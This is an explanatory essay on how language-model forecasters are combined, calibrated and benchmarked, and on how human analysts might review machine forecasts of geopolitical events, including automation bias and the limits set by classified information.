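A language model generates text partly at random, so the same question can produce a different probability each time. Developers take advantage of this by asking repeatedly and combining the answers. In the autumn 2025 survey, 86% of the winners combined several forecasts.

One common method works with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

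which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. If five runs give 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, their log-odds average −0.87, which converts back to 29.5%. This is almost the same as the ordinary average. If the lowest run misreads the question and answers 1% instead of 20%, however, averaging the log-odds gives 18%, while the median stays at 30%. Metaculus uses the median when it combines bots' answers to yes-or-no questions. Other systems hand the answers to a further model, which compares the reasoning and decides. Cassi AI's does this, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026.

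Averaging removes only the errors that differ between runs. If all five runs read the same planted story, all five will be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will look like strength. Let each run's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ. The error of the average of n runs then has variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

When the errors of different runs have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five runs reduces the variance by 16%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by just under 20%. With a correlation of 0.4, averaging five runs reduces it by 48%. The maker of one open-source bot added Grok, xAI's model, to an ensemble of other companies' models because he wanted a member whose errors differed from the rest.

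Adding weak forecasters to a team makes its forecasts less accurate. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared bot teams of different sizes with its professional forecasters, using a score where zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the bots were less accurate. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about fifty.

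### Correcting the calibration

Before release, the scaffold can correct a habit of overconfidence or underconfidence. The usual correction, Platt scaling, multiplies the average log-odds by one number and adds another:

final log-odds = a × (average log-odds) + b

The developers choose the values of a and b that would have given the best scores on questions with known answers. With b at zero, an a below 1 moves every forecast towards 50%, which helps an overconfident model, and an a above 1 makes forecasts more extreme. For example, an a of 0.8 turns the 29.5% into 33%, and an a of 1.3 turns it into 24%. Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadian analysts' underconfidence in a similar way.

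*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the correction improved bots' Brier scores by only 0.016 on yes-or-no questions in two quarterly tournaments. The correction helps only if new questions resemble the ones it was fitted to. A model might be underconfident about elections and overconfident about wars, and a correction fitted mainly to elections would then make its war forecasts even more overconfident. The overall score could still improve, which would hide the error.

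Many developers also limit their forecasts to a range, such as 3% to 97%. Metaculus's scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and the limits reduce the points a bot can lose by misreading one article. They make less sense for forecasting wars, because if the true chance of an attack is 0.5%, a 3% floor makes it look six times as likely.

### Statistical conflict models

A statistical model is easier to audit than this process. A simple one might calculate the log-odds of an attack as −4, plus 0.5 for each armed clash last month, plus 1.2 if troops have massed on the border. With three clashes and massed troops, the log-odds are −1.3 and the forecast is 21%. If an auditor finds that two of the clashes were one event under two names, she can change three to two and get 14%, so the mistake had raised the forecast by seven percentage points. The effect of removing a document from a language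 model's evidence is harder to measure, because the model's answer also varies by chance from run to run. Real conflict models are usually more complicated, but an auditor can still rerun one with a changed entry and compare the results.

A model can forecast only the outcome its builders chose. A model that estimates whether a country will see 25 battle deaths next month cannot estimate whether that country will close its airspace. A recall of reserve doctors will not affect the forecast unless somebody has collected decades of data on doctors. And if local reporters stop covering a region because it has become too dangerous, recorded clashes may fall while real ones increase.

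SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from an American think tank, identifies two promising uses of AI in this field. The first is using more data to track indicators of conflict risk more accurately, which suits a statistical model well. The second is working out what could happen immediately after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services seldom watch. A language model has the advantage in this second use because nobody will have built a table of data on an event that has just happened.

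### Why tests on old questions mislead

Developers would like to test a system on thousands of questions whose answers are already known, but the Fog of War study recognised that those answers may also be in the model's training data. Telling the model to ignore later events does not work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers told models to disregard the outcomes.

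The answer can also leak in through search. A tester might restrict the model to articles from before January 2025, but a page from December 2024 may have been edited the following April to mention "the months before the war". Search engines also get dates wrong. *AIA Forecaster* found leaks in 1.65% of the search results in its tests. If such leaks fell at random and a system read 30 results for each question, about 39% of its forecasts would draw on at least one leak.

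Several early claims that models had equalled the best humans rested on tests of this kind. In one, a system scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. The researchers applied Platt scaling to the system's forecasts but not to the crowd's, and without it the system scored 0.0999. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the original result. The *AIA Forecaster* system scored 0.108 on old questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A later live comparison with prediction markets used only 64 questions, too few to show which was more accurate.

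Old questions are still useful for development. A company can wipe its bot's memory, change an instruction and run the same question again, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains, and no analyst can do that. Live tests are better for measuring accuracy. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, the current name for its AI benchmark, it emphasised that nobody can train a model on answers that do not yet exist. However, a forecast about 2031 cannot be scored until 2031, by which time the agency will probably have replaced the model that made it.

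### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a live test with a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software generates the others from data series, such as share prices or ACLED's counts of armed conflict events. Experts and members of the public made forecasts on 200 of the questions.

In October 2025, superforecasters still led on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The institute extrapolated that models would catch up in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

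By July 2026 the institute considered that AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters, but it did not claim that they were better. It could not statistically distinguish the scores of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind from those of the superforecasters. If machine and humans were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41% of the time for Cassi AI's system and about 15% of the time for the other two companies' systems. These figures do not prove equality, since a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

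The machines do best on questions that software generates from data series, where they can look up numbers and calculate base rates quickly. On an early leaderboard that counts only those questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. Questions from the markets more often concern single events with no long data series. In July, Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and the institute described it as the first named system to do so.

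This result is less impressive than it sounds because the superforecasters last answered in 2024 and faced different questions from the ones models face now. The institute therefore has to estimate how they would have done, and it concedes that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that the humans left two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the outcome, but its point is sound. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

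For the market questions, forecasters received the current market price along with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether any of them improved on that price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of statistical tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. A bot could therefore get a respectable score by repeating the price. For the secretary's question, there may be no market price, or only one from a thin market that state A could manipulate cheaply.

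### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus compares a team of its best bots with a team of professional forecasters ("Pros") and hides the Pros' answers so that the bots cannot copy them. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. If the Pros give an attack a 30% chance and the bots give it 25%, the bots score −18 if the attack happens and +7 if it does not.

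| Tournament | Bots' average score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots showed no clear improvement in the first four tournaments, then closed almost the entire gap with the Pros. In the 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros did better on 64% of those 99, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were slightly behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and ahead on numeric questions (3.5), although both samples were small.

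Individual bots looked weaker than the team. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. Metaculus considers this ranking less rigorous than the team comparison, because luck affects the results more when so many entrants compete. But the ranking is still relevant to an agency that plans to run one model rather than ten.

The scaffold also affects accuracy. In autumn 2025, the five best bots beat the plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, a gain equal to about nine months of progress in the models themselves.

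On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of people and bots compete directly against each other in it. According to Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

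The Cup is weaker evidence than the matched comparison with the Pros. Its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and first place among hundreds of entrants can be partly luck. In August, while the competition was still running, the Preseen collaborator who writes Telling the Future called recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than stringent head-to-head contests. However, three places in the top five are hard to attribute to luck alone, and they agree with the spring result and with ForecastBench. The best systems probably now forecast short-range public questions about as well as very good human forecasters. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while a FutureSearch forecast costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

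### How far these questions resemble a policymaker's

The Cup's questions covered the price of Brent crude, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. One question in the spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver, and geopolitics was one of its 17 categories. *AIA Forecaster* criticises the relevance of live benchmarks in general, citing questions on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. A minister might well want a forecast of the oil price, but a score on such questions does not show how accurately a machine forecasts wars, which are too rare for a tournament of this size to test.

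Long-range forecasts are nearly untested. The Cup covers only four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, which predates the July results, points out that the benchmark's settled questions are weighted towards the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but he has no rigorous test to support this. There is no useful record comparing human and machine accuracy on forecasts like the assessment that missile numbers will grow until 2035.

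Policymakers also often ask conditional questions, such as how the chance of an attack would change if the secretary sent two ships. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts, about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed thought that models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

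Even a correct conditional forecast might mislead the secretary. Governments tend to send ships when they already expect trouble, so attacks may be more common after ships arrive even if ships deter attackers. To study the difference between what follows a decision and what the decision causes, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what happens, which they cannot do in a real crisis.

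Forecasts of an adversary's intentions are even harder to test. "Has A's president decided to attack?" cannot serve as a test question, because it may be decades before anyone outside his circle learns the answer. An agency can ask about visible steps instead, but a model may forecast those steps well and still be wrong about the decision. The public benchmarks also don't measure how much accuracy a model loses without secret reporting.

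Tests closer to intelligence work are scarce. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) collected 413 papers that matched its subject and methods, but cautions against treating the whole set as direct evidence about statecraft. In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) came nearer to an agency's daily work by studying how well models can combine satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents to answer strategic questions. They ran what they call a preliminary uplift study, which measures how much AI adds to what people can do. Combining such material helps an agency establish where A's brigades are today, but forecasting what they will do next is a separate skill that needs to be scored separately.

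ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest* offered prize money for evaluations of strategic decisions, on the grounds that none existed for questions such as whether to escalate or what to believe. An agency could also build its own test by quietly running a model on the questions its policymakers ask and scoring the answers once the outcomes are known.

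## Whether human review improves a machine forecast

Suppose the agency has run that test and the model has scored well. An analyst reads the forecast of a 30% chance of attack before the secretary sees it. She can block the forecast, change the number (perhaps to 20%), or keep the number and add an explanation, such as a note that the model's latest report on the army is four weeks old.

A reviewer can block a machine forecast, change its number, or add a note explaining it, and an agency needs different evidence to judge each. To judge blocking, it has to count the bad forecasts the reviewer stops and the good ones she stops by mistake. To judge changes, it can score each forecast before and after she altered it. A note doesn't change the score, so the agency would have to find out whether the reader understands the forecast better, or makes better decisions, with the note than without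 it. Researchers have mostly studied changes to the number.

### When averaging two forecasts helps

Suppose the analyst makes her own forecast and the agency averages it with the machine's. Each forecast misses the true chance by some error. Let m be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the machine's error, a the typical size of the analyst's, and r the correlation between the two. If neither forecaster leans high or low overall, the error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, and its variance is

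(m² + a² + 2rma) / 4

Averaging a machine's forecast with that of a less accurate analyst can improve it, but only if the analyst's errors differ enough from the machine's. For example, suppose the standard deviation of the error is m = 0.10 for the machine and a = 0.15 for the analyst, and r is the correlation between their errors. The machine alone has an error variance of 0.0100. If r is 0.2, averaging gives (0.0100 + 0.0225 + 0.0060) / 4 = 0.0096, which is slightly better. If r is 0.6, it gives (0.0100 + 0.0225 + 0.0180) / 4 = 0.0126, which is worse. In this example, averaging helps only when r is below 0.25.

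These variances are also the avoidable part of the expected Brier score. Averaging lowers the expected score by 0.0004 in the good case and raises it by 0.0026 in the bad one.

Giving this analyst half the weight is generous. The weight on her forecast that minimises the variance is

(m² − rma) / (m² + a² − 2rma)

This comes to 26% when r is 0.2 and 7% when r is 0.6, and the variance falls to 0.0082 and 0.0099 respectively. Once r passes m/a, which is 0.67 here, her forecast should get no weight. An agency has to estimate these quantities from past scores, which may be misleading. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which combines language models' predictions with forecasts from other sources, warns that past competence does not guarantee future reliability.

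The calculation also assumes that the analyst has no bias. Suppose she fears missing an attack and puts her forecasts ten points too high on average. An equal-weight average is then five points too high, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and raises the 0.0096 to 0.0121, making the machine alone the better choice.

How closely an analyst's errors correlate with the machine's depends partly on how the agency organises the work. An analyst who sees the machine's forecast before making her own estimate will probably stay close to it and share its errors. Even if she makes her estimate first, their errors will overlap if both read the same newspapers. According to a survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one who duplicates what the group already has. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity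 under Uncertainty* (2026) uses prompts that tell the model to make errors in the opposite direction from people's.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The agencies' research arm, IARPA, tested human and machine forecasters together in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe SAGE, the system they entered in the trial that ran from April to November 2019. The trial had 398 questions on subjects from battle deaths to oil prices. SAGE's 547 forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to see historical data alone, the data with a statistical model's forecast, or both with the option to adjust the model. A control group of 538 people used a separate platform with no charts or models.

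SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065 and the control group's best scored 0.3398, a 10% improvement. (The competition used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are double those used elsewhere in these pages.)

Very little of that improvement came from adding machine forecasts to the final mix. Benjamin and colleagues reconstructed the result in stages. Applying their method of combining people's forecasts to the control group alone accounted for about 31% of the improvement. Applying it to both groups of people brought the figure to 97%, and adding the models' forecasts supplied the last 3%. SAGE's best method used the control group's forecasters as well as its own, so part of its lead may come from having more forecasters.

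The models could also help by influencing the people who saw their forecasts. On questions that the strongest model covered, groups with access to model forecasts produced combined forecasts with 6% better Brier scores than groups without access, though this effect was not statistically significant on its own. Individual forecasters with model access did no better on average than the control group, but the more skilled ones did better. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that people need enough expertise to know when to use a model's forecast. Half an hour of training may help with this, since forecasters whose training covered probability and how far to trust models later outperformed untrained ones by about half a standard deviation.

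Professional analysts probably resemble the skilled forecasters more than the average ones, so their review may help. However, SAGE mostly used simple models that extend a series of past figures, and an analyst can easily see that such a model does not account for a coup last night. A language model may draw on reports of the coup, which makes it harder for the analyst to tell what its forecast leaves out.

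### What happens when managers adjust forecasts

Companies have far more experience of adjusting individual machine forecasts. Software predicts how much of each product customers will buy, and planners change the figure if they know about something the software doesn't account for, such as a promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 of these forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate.

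A plausible explanation is that planners make large changes when they have learned something and small ones because they feel they ought to contribute. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, reported that planners at the four companies adjusted too often, and asked readers whether accuracy would change if they made half as many adjustments. An analyst behaves like these planners if she lowers the attack forecast from 30% to 27% because it feels high, but not if she lowers it to 10% because she has learned that the brigades have returned to barracks.

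Upward adjustments were also much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism among sales planners. Intelligence analysts may lean towards warning, because a missed attack leads to an inquiry and a false alarm usually does not. If they do, their upward changes would deserve the same suspicion. An agency could check by scoring upward and downward changes separately.

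Measuring whether human review improves a machine forecast requires keeping both the original forecast and the revised one. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) lists bias, overreaction and undocumented changes among the known problems of manual adjustment. Planners who forecast sales have an advantage over intelligence analysts because they see the sales figures within weeks and can learn from their mistakes. Even so, people do not always improve on the software. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment in retail in which fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short.

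### Why combinations often do worse than the machine

Other fields provide much broader evidence, though most of it does not concern forecasting. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they did worse than the better of people or AI alone by about 0.23.

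The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and an AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same set, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

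Nearly all of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using 420 papers, and found a similar result. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone, though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so individual figures may contain errors. The main finding is more credible because it agrees with the earlier, manual review.

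*The hybrid confirmation tree* brings the question back to forecasting. It tests a simple procedure in which a person and a machine answer yes or no independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. Let h be the chance that a person is right and k the chance that the machine is right. If their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

hk + h²(1 − k) + h(1 − h)k

With h = 0.7 and k = 0.8, this gives an accuracy of 0.826, compared with 0.8 for the machine alone. The second person is needed in only 38% of cases.

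In practice, the errors were not independent. *The hybrid confirmation tree* applies the procedure to six datasets, including forecasts from IARPA's competition and from ForecastBench. In all six, the procedure was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human answers, but it was less accurate than the machine alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), in which people and models predicted the success of new ventures, likewise reports that averaging in the best human expert's predictions did not improve on the best model.

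An agency therefore has to know whether its analysts or its model forecast better on each kind of question. The best systems now roughly match superforecasters on short-range public questions, and most analysts are not superforecasters. An ordinary reviewer who freely changes the model's numbers on those questions will probably make the forecasts worse. Too few forecasts of rare events such as wars have been scored to show whether analysts or models predict them better, and an analyst with access to secret reports may have the advantage.

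### People working with language models

Direct studies of people forecasting with language models are more encouraging but harder to interpret. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a preregistered study (the researchers fixed their plan in advance) in which people forecast more accurately with a language model's help, even when the model had been prompted to be overconfident. The study did not establish why, but answering a model's arguments might make people think harder, whatever the quality of its numbers. The study also does not show that analysts improve the model's own forecasts.

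There is also some evidence for the second claim. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues showed models the median forecast of a human crowd, and the models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%. It also describes an experiment in which mixed groups of between 2 and 16 people and models outperformed groups of only people or only models. An agency should be careful about applying these results to a single reviewer, because a crowd's median cancels out many individual mistakes that could remain in one analyst's opinion. The models of 2024 also had more room for improvement than later ones.

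*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot on how people use a model's answer. Three-person teams answered forecasting questions from Polymarket, a betting market. On a scale where 0 is perfect and a constant 50% forecast scores 25, people without a model averaged 14.7 and the four models alone averaged 5.5. Among the people who had a model, 24 mostly adopted its answer and scored 10.4. Nine used it to check a guess they had already made and scored 31.7. Another nine argued with it, asking what could intervene and what the market might be missing, and scored 3.8.

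The evidence behind the figure of 31.7 is weak, though the figure is alarming for anyone who thinks of review as a quick check. Ming sorted people into the three groups afterwards, based on how they had worked, so poor forecasters may have chosen the approach associated with that score. The groups were also very small, with nine in each. The best group's score was very close to the market's 3.5, and Ming plans to control the timing of forecasts against market prices more tightly in a replication. The pilot gives an agency a reason to test different ways of reviewing forecasts, but little reason to adopt any of them.

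Software can do some of the reviewing. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts became more accurate after three different frontier models reviewed one another's work, but did not improve when the reviewers were copies of the same model. A reviewer, whether an analyst or a model, is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the forecaster. An agency that used only software review would still be releasing forecasts that no human had vetted.

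### Accepting too readily and overruling too often

A reviewer can fail by accepting a machine's wrong answer (automation bias) or by rejecting a right one (algorithm aversion). Military history has deadly examples of both. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The organisations involved were used to relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

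*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on these failures with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong and labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI switched answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence that fades with experience. However, switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because people who switch after correct advice are using it properly.

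A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. After adjustment for other differences, the cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This suggests that agencies should show reviewers a model's record, although the experiment did not involve forecasting.

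Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of all the trials they analysed compared with 45.1%. Both groups did this far more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures probably overstate the problem. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice would supply (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). Some cadets counted as rejecting the advice may therefore have agreed with it from the start.

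The meta-analyses are better evidence of which failure does more harm. A person who always accepted the machine's answer would score exactly as well as the machine, so when a person and a machine together score worse than the machine alone, the person's changes to its answers must have done more harm than good. So where the machine is the better forecaster, overruling it too often is the more harmful failure on average.

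When a reviewer accepts a forecast too readily, the forecast is no worse than it would have been without review, but the secretary believes that somebody has checked it. This danger may grow as models improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has approved 400 sound forecasts in a row is poorly prepared to notice that the next one counts the same newspaper story five times.

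### When blocking bad forecasts pays

Suppose a model produces 1,000 forecasts and 50 are badly wrong, because of a misread question or a corrupted data series. A reviewer catches 30 of these, but also spoils 38 of the 950 good ones by blocking them. If each caught error saves an amount S and each spoiled forecast costs an amount C, review pays only if

30S > 38C

Review reduces the share of bad forecasts among those released from 5% to about 2%, but more than half of the 68 forecasts it blocks are good. Review is therefore worthwhile only if catching a bad forecast prevents more than 1.27 times the harm caused by blocking a good one, before counting the reviewer's time.

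The required ratio of 1.27 may be harder to meet than it looks. A badly wrong forecast of war could lead the secretary to mobilise troops for nothing, but one of the 38 spoiled forecasts might be a correct warning. Reviewers may be especially likely to block correct warnings, because a sound forecast of something nobody expects looks much like an error.

The case for blocking also weakens as the model improves. If only ten of the 1,000 forecasts are badly wrong and the reviewer's rates stay the same, she catches six bad forecasts and spoils about 40 good ones. Blocking is then worthwhile only if catching a bad forecast prevents, on average, at least 6.6 times as much harm as spoiling a good one causes.

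An agency could do better by reviewing only the forecasts most likely to be wrong. Near the end of IARPA's competition, Benjamin and colleagues had enough results to train a program to find forecasts that would score clearly worse than giving every outcome the same probability. Given one of these and one acceptable forecast, the program would identify the bad one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under a standard bell-curve assumption, a filter this accurate could flag about 210 of the 1,000 forecasts, including 22 of the 50 bad ones. The reviewer could spend almost five times as long on each flagged forecast but would never see the other 28 bad ones.

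Even with more time, reviewers will not always catch a bad forecast. Faulty data caused many of SAGE's worst machine forecasts, and Benjamin and colleagues found such faults hard to identify without laboriously rebuilding a data series from its source. An analyst who reads only the finished forecast is unlikely to notice them. Automatic data checks would probably catch more.

### What an added explanation can do

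Adding an explanation is the least risky contribution a reviewer can make, because the machine's number reaches the secretary unchanged, but it also has the least direct evidence behind it. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect on performance when the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence. *AutoAnalysis* found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but that analysis was exploratory and cannot establish cause. Both findings concern a machine's explanations to the person doing a task, so they provide little evidence about an analyst's notes to a minister.

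From a good note, the secretary might learn that the model had no reports from the past month, or that its 30% estimate includes border skirmishes. These facts help him decide how much to rely on the number. A note that merely makes the forecast sound sensible could do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. An agency could test its notes by giving officials the same forecasts with and without them, and checking whether the notes lead officials to rely more on good forecasts and less on bad ones.

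### The kind of review to prefer

The evidence favours having the analyst commit to her own forecast before she sees the machine's, which keeps her errors as independent of the machine's as possible. Software can then combine the two forecasts using weights based on their past scores, which stops her from giving her own view too much weight. If she has no useful record on that kind of question, the weight on her forecast should start small.

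She should then read the machine's reasoning and evidence and look for specific faults, such as a militia that the question omitted or a routine exercise that the model misclassified as mobilisation. If she finds one, the agency can correct the input and run the model again. She should change the number directly only if she can name a fact the model lacked or a mistake it made, not because 30% feels slightly high. This resembles the division of labour that *AutoAnalysis* associates with better results. The evidence is thin, since only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance.

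The agency should keep the original number, the revised one and the reason for the change, and score both numbers. Suppose an analyst repeatedly lowers 30% to 20%, and the true chance is 20%. Each change improves the expected Brier score by 0.01, but random variation typically shifts the difference between the two scores by about 0.08 on a single question. The agency would need about 250 such changes to distinguish the improvement clearly from luck. It should also score blocked forecasts to learn how many of them were good.

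Machine forecasts may contain too few errors to keep reviewers alert or to measure how often reviewers catch them. An agency could mix deliberately faulty forecasts with genuine ones in a training queue that never reaches policymakers, and count how many each reviewer finds. The agency would then know whether a reviewer's approval means she has checked the forecast.

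## Forecasts made without classified information

An analyst's best reason for changing a model's forecast is that she has seen a classified report the model never received. Experiments on human review provide little evidence about that case, because the participants generally had no classified information to add.

### Why a model may lack secret reports

Agencies keep secret documents on networks that do not connect to the internet. An analyst who pastes a classified report into a commercial chatbot sends it to a company's servers. She can instead use a model that runs inside the classified network, but that model usually cannot search the live web, so somebody has to copy public news across to it. Search matters a great deal to accuracy, so an agency may have to choose between a model with current news and one with classified information.

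Even people with security clearances cannot read every secret file. Agencies put their most sensitive material into compartments, such as one for the reports of a single well-placed agent, and admit only people who need it for their work. This "need-to-know" rule makes it hard for one model to serve a thousand analysts. The agency can give the model only the documents that all thousand may read, which would leave out the best ones. Or it can filter the documents according to who is asking, but then two analysts who ask the same question on the same morning could get forecasts of 30% and 63%.

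The forecast can also reveal a secret. If it jumps from 30% to 63% on a day without public news, anyone who sees both figures can guess that the agency has learned something, and A's security service would want to identify the source. Documents that are harmless on their own can also reveal secrets when combined. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, imagines a system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments. The system could predict which units are likely to be in trouble over the next 60 days, even though no single document contains that assessment.

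Bajak (2024) reports in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that CIA software could alert off-duty analysts to an important development, but the details were classified, so the alert only told them to come in and look. This won't work for a forecast, because leaving out the content would mean leaving out the number.

The risk grows if an agency trains a model on secrets. When a model reads a document to answer a question, the system can check whether the user may see that document. Training builds information from the documents into the model itself, and the system then cannot easily keep it from users who aren't cleared to see it. *Πεντάγωνο*, on the Greek news site myportal.gr, relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, that such a model could reveal an agent's name to military users without the right clearance. John Beieler,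 then ODNI's AI lead, told Bajak in 2024 that nobody could delete a piece of information from a language model and guarantee that it was gone. If the agency later discovered that the agent had invented his reports, it might have to go back to an earlier version of the model.

Some documents are classified by mistake, so a model without access to classified documents can miss useful information that didn't need to be secret. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures cause incorrect classifications and trap "vital data in stovepipes", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In an August notice, the Air Force had also complained of frequent overclassification.

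### Which models run on classified networks

In February 2026, Anthropic's AI was the only AI available in classified settings, and access was through third parties, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*. That month, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Since then, one court has permanently blocked a designation of the company as a security risk, while an appeals court has upheld another designation that lets the Pentagon remove its products, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

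On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, two of the Pentagon's security grades. An agreement to deploy a model does not mean the model has been deployed, and some of these companies are better known for chips or cloud computing than for models.

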